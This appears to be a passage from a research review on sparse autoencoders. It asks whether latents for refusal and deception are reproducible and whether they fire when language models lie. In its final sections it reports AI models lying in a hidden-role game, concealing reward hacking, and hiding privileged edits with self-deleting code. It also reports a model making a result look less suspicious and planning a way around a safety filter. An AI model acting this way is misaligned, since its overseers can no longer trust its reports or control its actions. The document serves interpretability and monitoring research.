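As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged before the decoder directions are reproducible across seeds, which makes it a poor guide to when to stop training.

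The sparsity rule matters more. At an L0 of about 60, ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had 0.3% unstable latents, compared with 10% for TopK, but the ReLU dictionaries explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose likewise found L1 dictionaries more stable. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were also ReLU with an L1 penalty, so their reproducibility may be higher than the 30% found for Llama, but nobody appears to have tested this by repeating a run of that size.

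*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result, a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language models. This figure is the average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions, not the share of latents that match. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.55. The result therefore conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's than it seems to.

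Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two TopK dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Each input has to use exactly k latents, the reconstruction has to be essentially perfect, and the encoder has to recover the firing strengths from the reconstruction. The data must also include a special set of inputs, whose size for n latents in the theorem is

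k × (number of ways to choose k latents out of n)²

Even for 16 latents with 3 active, the theorem uses a set of 3 × 560², or 940,800, inputs. Such a set is sufficient, but a smaller one may also be enough. In the paper's experiment with these settings, TopK recovered the true features almost perfectly from 50,000 samples. Real dictionaries do not meet the theorem's conditions because they leave part of every activation unexplained.

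Two training runs can disagree even when both recover the features well. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 synthetic features, the best-matching latent for each feature was very close to it (0.95 on average), but two runs agreed less well (0.77) because they used the spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average match to the features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60. Language models probably resemble the second case, in which low agreement does go with poor recovery.

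Dictionaries can also become more stable across seeds by losing latents. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK training on a very small model, Pythia 70M. The share of alive latents that all three seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the dictionary whose counts they report, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were still alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600 while around 90% of the dictionary died. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 latents would have learned much the same things. If the frequency threshold applies here too, the smaller dictionary will also miss more of the rare concepts.

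### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks it is 50% likely that a model has a certain feature. If the model has it, the dictionary contains a latent that the auditor would recognise with probability c. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the model has the feature is

(1 − c) / (2 − c)

If c is 0.95, this is about 5%, and the auditor has learned a lot from the search. If c is 0.5, as for a concept right at the frequency threshold, it is 33%. For a much rarer concept with a c of 0.1, it is 47%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

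The search itself can lower c further. Anthropic researchers wrote in a June 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread post that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. A relevant latent may therefore fire without anyone noticing.

Because latents depend on the seed, searching dictionaries from several runs would help find concepts that get a latent in only some of them. It would help much less with concepts that are too rare for any run of that size, since every run has the same threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. To find rare concepts, though, I would search the whole pool, because keeping only the most reproducible latents could discard the ones that a single run tends to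 miss.

The 30% figure is the chance that a particular latent reappears, so it shouldn't be used as c, the chance that a concept has some latent. For example, two runs could both cover fraud but divide it into different kinds, and none of the latents would match. Measuring c would require repeating a concept count, like the one for London boroughs, on several seeds. Templeton and colleagues report one dictionary of each size, and the seed studies compare directions and explanations without starting from a list of concepts.

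Nobody seems to have tested whether safety-relevant latents are stable across seeds. The closest evidence is an informal comparison across dictionary sizes in the blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its author took 22 latents that Templeton and colleagues had listed as safety-relevant in the smallest dictionary and looked for related ones in their list for the largest. Seven had a counterpart, and 15, including latents for phishing and betrayal, did not.

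The tally is almost certainly too low, because it compares two published lists rather than the full dictionaries. A commenter on the post was 80% confident that a proper search would find more counterparts. Templeton and colleagues also describe latents for scam emails and treacherous turns in the largest dictionary, which seem close enough to phishing and betrayal to count. So I don't take 7 out of 22 as evidence that safety-relevant latents are unusually unstable.

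If the pattern in GPT-2 holds for larger models, a broad latent for deception should be among the more stable ones, since stable latents fire more frequently and are more likely to represent general meanings. Latents for particular kinds of deception would be less stable, and two auditors who train dictionaries with different seeds might find different ones.

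## Refusal: dictionaries trained on different data

Training two dictionaries on the same model with different text can help show whether a missing concept is absent from the model or only from a dictionary. In November 2024, researchers did this for refusal, where a chat model turns down a request, often because the request is harmful.

### A target that does not depend on any dictionary

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed how to find a direction for refusal without using an SAE. One runs a chat model on harmful and harmless requests, records its activation x just before it answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

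r = (average x on harmful requests) − (average x on harmless requests)

Interventions show that this refusal direction, and several of the latents described below, affect whether a model refuses. The model therefore uses the direction, so a dictionary meant to inventory the model's features should be able to express it.

To test this, one replaces every activation in the formula with the SAE's copy of it. The constant in the decoder appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of decoder directions:

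r̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here aᵢ is the average strength of latent i on harmful requests minus its average strength on harmless ones. If r̂ is close to r, the dictionary captures the direction, but it may need many latents to do so. If only a few of the weights are large, a person could inspect the latents involved.

Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic, so the target r may partly reflect subjects such as weapons or crime as well as refusal. Even an ideal dictionary might therefore need several latents to represent it. This matters less when two dictionaries are compared on the same target.

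### Web text against chat logs

The 2024 experiment used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same middle layer, using the same ReLU recipe and settings and 400 million tokens for each. They trained one on the Pile, a public collection of mostly web pages, books and code, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations between people and various chatbots. They wrapped the Pile texts in the model's chat format, as if a user had sent them, so that both sets of training data contained the special tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends.

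Neither dictionary was better by the usual measures. Each explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on and 74–75% on the other kind. On refusal, however, the chat dictionary's r̂ was much closer to r, even though that dictionary used fewer active latents on chat text (an L0 of 57, compared with 75).

The researchers then ranked each dictionary's latents by the size of their weights, kept the top k, and refitted the weights to match r as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to do better than one latent from the chat dictionary. They also read the texts on which the top three latents of each dictionary fired most strongly:

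| Rank | Web-text dictionary | Chat dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Turn markers, often after the assistant's reply (1.18) | End of a harmful request (1.55) |
| 2 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry (0.99) | End of a harmful request, often a sexual one (0.92) |
| 3 | End of a harmless request (−0.84) | End of a harmless request (−0.79) |

The numbers in brackets are the weights. A sensible search of the web-text dictionary, comparing harmful with harmless requests, would have ranked a latent for line breaks near the top.

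This dictionary did contain a latent related to refusal. The latent closest in direction to r often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" anywhere in the request, and the researchers interpreted it as a broad "referring to harm" latent. The chat dictionary's latent fired mostly on the turn markers after a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. An auditor who mistook the first latent for the second would confuse the presence of a dangerous topic with a decision about how to respond to it.

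The researchers list three main limits: they studied one small model, used only ReLU dictionaries, and trained one dictionary per dataset. Training only one per dataset is less of a concern here than it would be with TopK, because Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, like these, are more stable across seeds. The result also held for two more dictionaries. One, trained on 100 million tokens from only the users' side of the chat logs, beat the web-text dictionary on many of the tests, including how well it reproduced r. The other, trained on chat logs but on a different version of the model, did too.

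### Whether the model had the concept at all

The model did represent refusal, so a missing concept can't explain why the web-text dictionary failed. The refusal direction comes from the same model's activations at the same layer, and a dictionary trained on different text could express it.

The researchers trained the fourth dictionary on the base model, the version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B that had not yet been fine-tuned to act as an assistant, using chat logs as the text. This dictionary expressed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice between base and chat model.

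Models can learn to refuse some harmful requests before fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base and chat models also appeared to share a refusal direction. Adding the direction from either version to the base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%.

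The base models may have learned this from ChatGPT transcripts, since Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. The evidence that it shared a refusal direction with its chat version was mixed. A reply under the post reports that Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, refused 13%. So for some models and styles of refusal, a dictionary trained on the base model might have no refusal latent because the feature only appears with fine-tuning.

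Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested how well base-model dictionaries transfer in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents on the base models' activations on web text. Switching from web text to chat logs raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and also switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3 more. As in the 2024 comparison, changing the text made more difference than changing the model.

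Galichin and colleagues then looked for the latents behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents whose firing on the chat model's activations rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and did the same for the base model. Only 5 latents appeared in both lists. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposes existing features, so that they fire on requests where they did not fire before. If so, a label written from the base model's behaviour could be wrong for the chat model, even though the latent and its direction are the same.

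The small overlap may partly reflect how they prompted the two models. They took the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat format, but gave the base model a plain line break instead. The base models in the Kissane experiment often refused when the prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant. A base model might represent refusal in that format but not after a plain instruction, in which case some of the change comes from the format rather than fine-tuning.

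### Whether refusal is too rare in web text

The 2024 comparison suggests that rarity explains the missing latent. Text about harm is common on the web, but harmful instructions are not, and an SAE with 32,768 latents may lower its loss more by using them for something else. This fits the frequency threshold in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which would be about one in 33,000 tokens for a dictionary of this size. The dictionary trained only on users' messages also supports this explanation. Its training data had a quarter as many tokens and none of the replies, so the requests must have contained what helped.

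But chat logs differ from the Pile in more than the number of harmful requests. They also have shorter texts, more questions and a different mix of topics. A dictionary trained on them may also represent the end of a user's turn in more detail, and would then better express any direction measured there, whether or not it related to harm. The experiment shows that the training text affects how well a dictionary expresses the refusal direction. The rarity of harmful requests in the Pile is the most natural explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect here. Doing so would require training dictionaries on web text with known amounts of harmful requests added. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes a similar argument for medicine, that training on broad data leaves a dictionary little room for the finer concepts of a specialised field.

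Some more recent dictionaries have a refusal latent even though they were trained on web text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the chat versions of Qwen3, using only educational web pages. To find a refusal latent, they gave the model a request for help with hacking followed by a polite refusal, and looked for latents that fired often and strongly on the words of the refusal.

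They then strengthened the chosen latent while the model answered other requests. In the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 69% to 95% on the XSTest test set, but only from about 40% to 55% on WildGuard. Refusals of safe requests also rose, from 3% to 52% on XSTest. The latent clearly affects refusal, but its effect varies between test sets.

This weakens any general claim that web-text dictionaries lack refusal latents. It doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because that test measured whether the dictionary could express the model's state just before it answers, and He and colleagues did not test how well their latent does that. They selected the latent using the words of a refusal, and phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" are common in ordinary web text. They also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained such a phrase, so a latent for apologetic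 wording could score well. The models were also larger and newer than those in the 2024 test, and the dictionaries used a different sparsity rule. Repeating the 2024 comparison on Qwen3 with both kinds of text would show which of these differences matters.

### Refusal spread over many latents

If refusal is missing as a single latent, it may still be present as a combination. Galichin and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 2B. They took the latents that fired more on harmful requests and looked for the positive combination of their decoder directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The table gives its cosine similarity with that direction:

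| Latents combined | Chosen on the chat model | Chosen on the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A similarity of 0.51 is well above chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best combination of 64 random directions would typically reach only about 0.17 (the square root of 64/2,304). But the 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51 squared is 0.26). The rest must lie in other latents or in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

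Galichin and colleagues' method makes the dictionary look somewhat worse than it is, because they used only latents that fire more on harmful requests, and only with positive weights. In the 2024 comparison, the top three latents in both dictionaries included one for the end of harmless requests, which had a negative weight. Their method would leave that latent out.

Part of the spread may come from the model itself. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request that models refuse or should refuse. Some were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person with a body and a past. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and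 a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

Noise in the estimates can't explain this, because when Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from different requests of the same kind, the new direction had a similarity of at least 0.95 with the old one. A dictionary with a separate latent for each kind of refusal would then be describing the model correctly, even if an auditor expected only one refusal latent.

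Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations with enough strength made it refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The wording of the refusals differed by direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, for example, Gemma cited its own nature or inability to act in every refusal.

To find out what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, which were also trained on general text. For each type of request, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each fired on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. They describe a core of latents common to all 11 types and a tail of latents tied to a particular style or subject. In the middle layer of three, 893 latents were among the top 1,000 for every type.

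I doubt the core is this large. Joad and colleagues looked at a single token position, where many latents probably never fire, and these would all tie at a difference of zero. If ties fill the bottom of each list in the same order, the lists will agree partly because they share latents that never fired. Ten of the 11 types also shared one pool of harmless requests, which makes their rankings more alike. The similar effects of the 11 directions are better evidence for a common core than the count of 893.

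Searching the same dictionaries by label can be unreliable for this behaviour, because a latent's label can change with the data used to produce it. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each latent from the 20 requests that activated it most strongly, once using all the data and again using separate subsets. GPT-4 labelled one latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on requests that need abilities the model lacks. It described another as about missing input in one run, malware and publishing private information in a second, and transcribing attached files in a third.

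Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents respond to different things in different contexts. A simpler explanation is that the latents respond generally to requests the model won't fulfil, and that GPT-4 could only describe the requests it saw. If it saw only requests about crimes, it would write a label about crimes. Either way, someone searching the labels for "refusal" would probably not find these latents.

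### Latents for the wording of a refusal

A dictionary can also divide refusal by how it sounds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B responds to factual questions it can't answer. The model either says it doesn't know or confabulates, meaning it confidently makes up an answer. Of 784 questions, it answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All the refusals were to questions about events after the end of its training data.

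Kazei examined the activations just before the answer with a dictionary from Qwen-Scope, a public collection trained on the base versions of Qwen models. He looked for latents that fired more before refusals than before wrong answers. He found several for different styles of language, rather than a single refusal latent. Separate latents matched hedging about the present moment, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, the first person and apology. Another matched the word "As", which begins the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

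The latent for this opening fired before every refusal, so its recall was perfect. But it also fired before 49% of the wrong answers, or about 197 of them. An auditor who treated each firing as a refusal would have been correct in 147 of 344 cases, a precision of 43%. How strongly the latent fired might separate refusals from wrong answers better than whether it fired.

The apology latent's label can mislead. The latent fired before 97% of refusals, although the model's refusals contained no apologies, and strengthening it produced none. Strengthening the latent for the opening did change the answers in a test on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. It made "As" or a similar refusal opening the most likely first word every time, but only about a third of the completed answers were refusals. The others began like a refusal and went on to answer the question. Counting refusals by typical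 phrases, as He and colleagues did, could wrongly include some of these answers.

Kazei also searched all 32,768 latents for one that marked confabulation and found none. The latents that fired more before wrong answers related to topics, phrasing and answer format. He suggests that the model has no special state for confabulation, and that it answers by default and gets the answer wrong when it lacks the fact.

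The dictionary alone can't establish this, since it explained only 50% of the variance in these activations and Kazei searched just one dictionary at one layer. Linear probes that he trained to predict whether an answer would be correct provide better evidence. On the same 784 questions, the probes for Qwen3-1.7B did at most about 3 percentage points better than classifiers that used only features of the question, so the activations may have contained little for the dictionary to miss. The advantage was about 4 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA, two standard sets of trivia questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was about 25 and 21 points on the same two sets. That model's activations clearly contain related information, so a failed search for a confabulation latent there would be stronger evidence that the dictionary had missed something.

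These are refusals for lack of knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether they use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues' result suggests that the two would overlap only in part. The distinction between a latent for the decision to refuse and a latent for the usual wording of a refusal probably applies to both kinds.

### Latents that only look specific to the chat model

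Training can also make a dictionary overstate how many concepts belong to a model's behaviour as an assistant. This happened with crosscoders, which are dictionaries that two models share. Researchers train a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version together, hoping to find what fine-tuning added. Each latent has a single firing strength for both models but two decoder directions, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model:

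copy of the base activation = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + constant

copy of the chat activation = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + constant

If the length of uᵢ is close to zero, the latent adds almost nothing to the base model's copy. Researchers had interpreted such "chat-only" latents as concepts that the model learned in fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of them result from the L1 penalty. In a crosscoder, this penalty is the sum of zᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) over all latents, and it can make a latent falsely appear chat-only in two ways.

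It can shrink a direction to nothing. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, and the feature it stands for has a strength s in one of the models. If the crosscoder gives that model's direction a length ℓ, the squared error plus the penalty is

(s − ℓ)² + λℓ

which is lowest at ℓ = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the same feature has strength 0.15 in the base model, it gets a length of zero there. The latent then looks chat-only, although the base model has the feature too.

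The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. A shared latent that fires at strength 1, with a direction of length one in each model, adds 2 to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same inputs at the same strength, with directions of the same length, add 1 each, so the total is the same. A concept that both models have can therefore end up as two latents that each seem specific to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

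To detect shrinkage and duplication, they found the scaling of each chat-only latent's contribution that best fit the base model's activations, and divided it by the best scaling for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. They applied this test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, because shrinkage leaves the feature in the error while duplication puts it in the reconstruction.

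In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. The worst affected were also the hardest to interpret, so the L1 penalty seems to have added mostly latents that nobody could name, and fewer convincing but false safety concepts. A BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and it discourages duplicates because it limits how many latents can be active.

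Several refusal latents survived the correction. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and fires strongly on a remark about disliking French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb. An auditor who tested only that latent with the bomb question might conclude that the model didn't recognise the danger. Others respond to false statements by the user and to personal questions about the model. Counting these latents would still exaggerate how many separate behaviours fine-tuning produced, since several of them each cover part of refusal.

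The corrected crosscoder also misses some of the difference between the base and chat models. When Minder and colleagues added everything it had captured of that difference to the base model's activations, the gap between the two models' predictions shrank by 78% over the first nine tokens of an answer, but by only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference as its latents did. The study covered only the middle layers of small models.

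A crosscoder also cannot show whether fine-tuning created a latent's concept or, as Galichin and colleagues propose, only changed when the concept is active. For refusal, the second seems more likely, at least in part. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which mean little to a base model. When Kissane and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 9B the official chat format, it mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. With a slightly different format, it refused harmful requests, apparently using the same direction as the chat model. A crosscoder that compares the two versions only on the official format could therefore list refusal as new to the chat model even though the base model already had it.

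## Deception: labelled latents observed while models lie

Unlike a refusal, a lie in a model's answer reads like any other statement, so auditors would like a latent that fires when a model lies. Dictionaries contain latents with labels such as "deception", but few studies have observed these latents while a model was lying.

### Deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched for safety-relevant latents using prompts on topics such as AIs pretending to be good. They found latents for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Others responded to sycophantic praise, scam emails, biological weapons and backdoors in code. Such a search shows that a dictionary has some latents related to dishonesty, but not how many are missing.

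The texts shown for these latents are mostly about people. The latent for treacherous turns fires on passages about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market, and about prosecutors who go back on a deal. The latent for biding time fires on passages about characters waiting for revenge.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed them at several times their highest observed strength. With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With the sycophantic praise latent also at five times its maximum, it congratulated a user on inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses", though it normally points out that the saying is old. With the scam latent at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email, which it would otherwise refuse to do. Steering with these latents can cause dishonest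 or harmful behaviour, but the tests don't show that the latents are active when Claude deceives someone without being steered.

In one test, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Claude replied that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When the researchers raised that latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The test used only one prompt, but an auditor who searched the labels for "lying" would have missed the latent for internal conflicts.

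Templeton and colleagues write that many of these latents could plausibly be useful for safety, but that they had not shown this for any of them. They were encouraged that some latents respond both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it. Their latent for security vulnerabilities, for example, fires on articles about vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. If deception latents generalised in the same way, one learned from stories about liars would also fire when the model itself lies.

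### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* studied deception in a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which side they are on. Each model continued the game from a prepared transcript that stops in the sixth round, when the model, secretly the Fascist Leader, is a candidate for president. Two other players ask directly whether it is a Fascist or a Liberal. If the model wins the election, its side wins the game immediately. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win.

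All 38 models lied at least once. The strongest ones lied in every trial, while Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. In a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties, all six models tested lied. The rates are rough because each model had only 2–30 trials and the researchers lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. The game still provides the clear examples of lies needed to study latents.

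The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of about 16,000 latents, searching its automatic labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they found, labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

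The paper gives no firing rates for these latents. An appendix makes the result less clear by listing two of the four silent latents, along with the secrecy latent, as "consistently flagged", without an explanation of whether they fired or only came up in the keyword search.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers used a dashboard from the company Goodfire to turn latents up or down while the model played the snail version. They tried more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and concealment. Turning the latents labelled for deception up or down did not stop the model from claiming to be a snail. For comparison, they turned down a latent for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

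This adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppressing a latent that is already silent changes nothing, so the failure may only repeat the Gemma test's finding. Turning up a deception latent also can't reveal much when the model is already lying. The banana latent differs in both respects, because it was presumably active whenever bananas came up.

The researchers also list three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the model much less coherent.
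- Maximising a latent for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising a latent for "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

The third exception is the most informative because the model wasn't already lying. It suggests that at least one latent with a deception label can influence whether the model lies, which fits the results for Claude 3 Sonnet and counts against the broader claim that no such latent can.

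### What a silent deception latent can mean

The simplest explanation is that these latents respond to text about deception, not to the act of deceiving. If so, they should fire on the game's full prompt, which introduces "A game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and has a rule about deception in speeches. However, the researchers ran a shortened prompt with Gemma and do not report results for the prompt and the answer separately, so it is unclear whether the latents fired on these passages.

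A second set of examples makes the explanation less convincing. The researchers ran the same latents on transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 acted as a stockbroker and hid its insider trading from its managers. Most of the deception latents did not fire here either. Gemma was reading these lies rather than writing them, so a latent that recognises deception in text could reasonably be expected to fire. Perhaps the latents fire only when the text names or describes the deception, as news articles and novels usually do.

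The labels may also be wrong. The researchers took them from a public website and did not test them, for example by checking whether the "deception and betrayal" latent fires on new stories about betrayal. The secrecy latent's label needs the same test. The game involves hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a latent for secrecy might fire on every transcript, whether or not the model is lying.

The researchers could check whether a latent responds to the lie by assigning the model to the Liberals and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged, so that the answer "I am a Liberal" would be true. Any latent that fired equally in both versions would be responding to the game or the wording, not the lie. The paper reports no such comparison, and it lists the need for more control conditions among its limitations.

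Absorption is also possible. A latent for hidden-role games or false political promises might carry the deception direction in these cases, leaving the general latent inactive. Suppressing one latent at a time did not stop the lies, which would be expected under absorption but also under the other explanations. Ablating each active latent would help to distinguish the explanations.

Finally, the model may represent bluffing in a game differently from deceiving a user. Bluffing is a normal part of *Secret Hitler*, and replacing the Fascists with slugs removes the politics but leaves the bluffing in place. The prompt also tells the model to care only about winning, and the researchers accept that this instruction rules out any claim about spontaneous deception.

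The study therefore can't rule out any of the four explanations. If its observations are accurate, these particular latents don't reliably detect lies, since they missed most of a set of obvious ones. The dictionary may still contain a latent for lying, because the researchers only examined latents whose labels suggested lying.

### Choosing latents by when they fire

An auditor can ignore the labels and look for latents that fire differently when a model deceives. *The Secret Agenda* does this with 149 prompts about insider trading. The researchers sorted a Llama model's responses by whether it carried out the trade, only identified it, or did neither (counted as a refusal). They ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between trades and refusals. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the two groups formed separate clusters, both with a dictionary for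 an 8-billion-parameter model and with one for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The paper contrasts this success with the failure of the labelled latents in the game. But the two groups differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied. In the dictionary for the smaller model, the most useful latents had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". Answers that place an order contain more of this material than refusals do, so the clusters may only separate trading from not trading. The researchers also don't report testing the selected latents on new prompts. With about 65,000 latents and 149 prompts, some will differ between the groups by chance.

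*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tests lying more closely by instructing a model to answer truthfully or deceptively about the same true and false statements. At each layer, the researchers took the two latents that differed most between the instructions. Some fired under one instruction and rarely under the other. So a dictionary can have latents that track instructed lying, whatever their labels, though they might be tracking the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

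The blog post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this when asked. The post compared how strongly 65,536 latents fired on 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. Forty-three latents fired more on the concealing answers by a strict statistical test, although one of the five listed as examples misses the stated threshold.

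The latents were probably detecting evasive wording. One fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the question followed by a change of subject. The model also received each answer without the question, and had not written the answer during the test. When the author included the whole conversation, the difference disappeared. These latents might still help spot evasive answers, but a model could avoid activating them by concealing its objective in plainer language.

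Latents selected by comparing two kinds of text often respond to typical words rather than to the concept itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that fired more on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words typical of reasoning into ordinary text. This activated 45–90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The same test would be easy to run on latents for deception, by inserting phrases typical of answers that conceal something into honest answers.

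### Concealment in audits of Claude

The strongest published evidence that latents can respond to deceptive conduct comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model saved during its training as an assistant. It then used pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested.

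The researchers used these latents to monitor transcripts from the model's training. The system flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

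This filtering step is direct evidence that latents chosen for misconduct also fire on text about misconduct, and it shows that they don't fire only on such text. A latent for "strategic manipulation" fired when the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work. Latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired when the model found an unapproved way to run commands.

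In two cases, early versions of the model covered up their actions. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges and made the code delete itself afterwards. It wrote a comment explaining that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote and ran the code.

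In the other case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident and makes this step close to a control for what followed. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired when the model submitted the answer with a wider margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

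The change within one transcript makes it unlikely that the latents were responding to the general subject. But the model's visible reasoning discussed how to avoid an implausibly precise result, so the latents could still have been responding to those words. A third case is better evidence on this point. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned a way around the block. Latents for secrecy and evasion fired on its description of the plan, although the text mentioned neither.

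Even there, the latents do not establish that Mythos Preview intended to deceive. Anthropic had also trained a model to describe individual activations in words, and those descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked evading a check rather than believing that doing so was wrong.

The card also makes the steering results from the game harder to interpret. Anthropic found that turning a latent for "unsafe and risky code" down or up made the model less likely to search for credentials it had not been given. When the latent was turned down, the model did not consider searching for them, and when it was turned up, the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. If deception latents work similarly, strengthening a correctly labelled one could make a model more honest.

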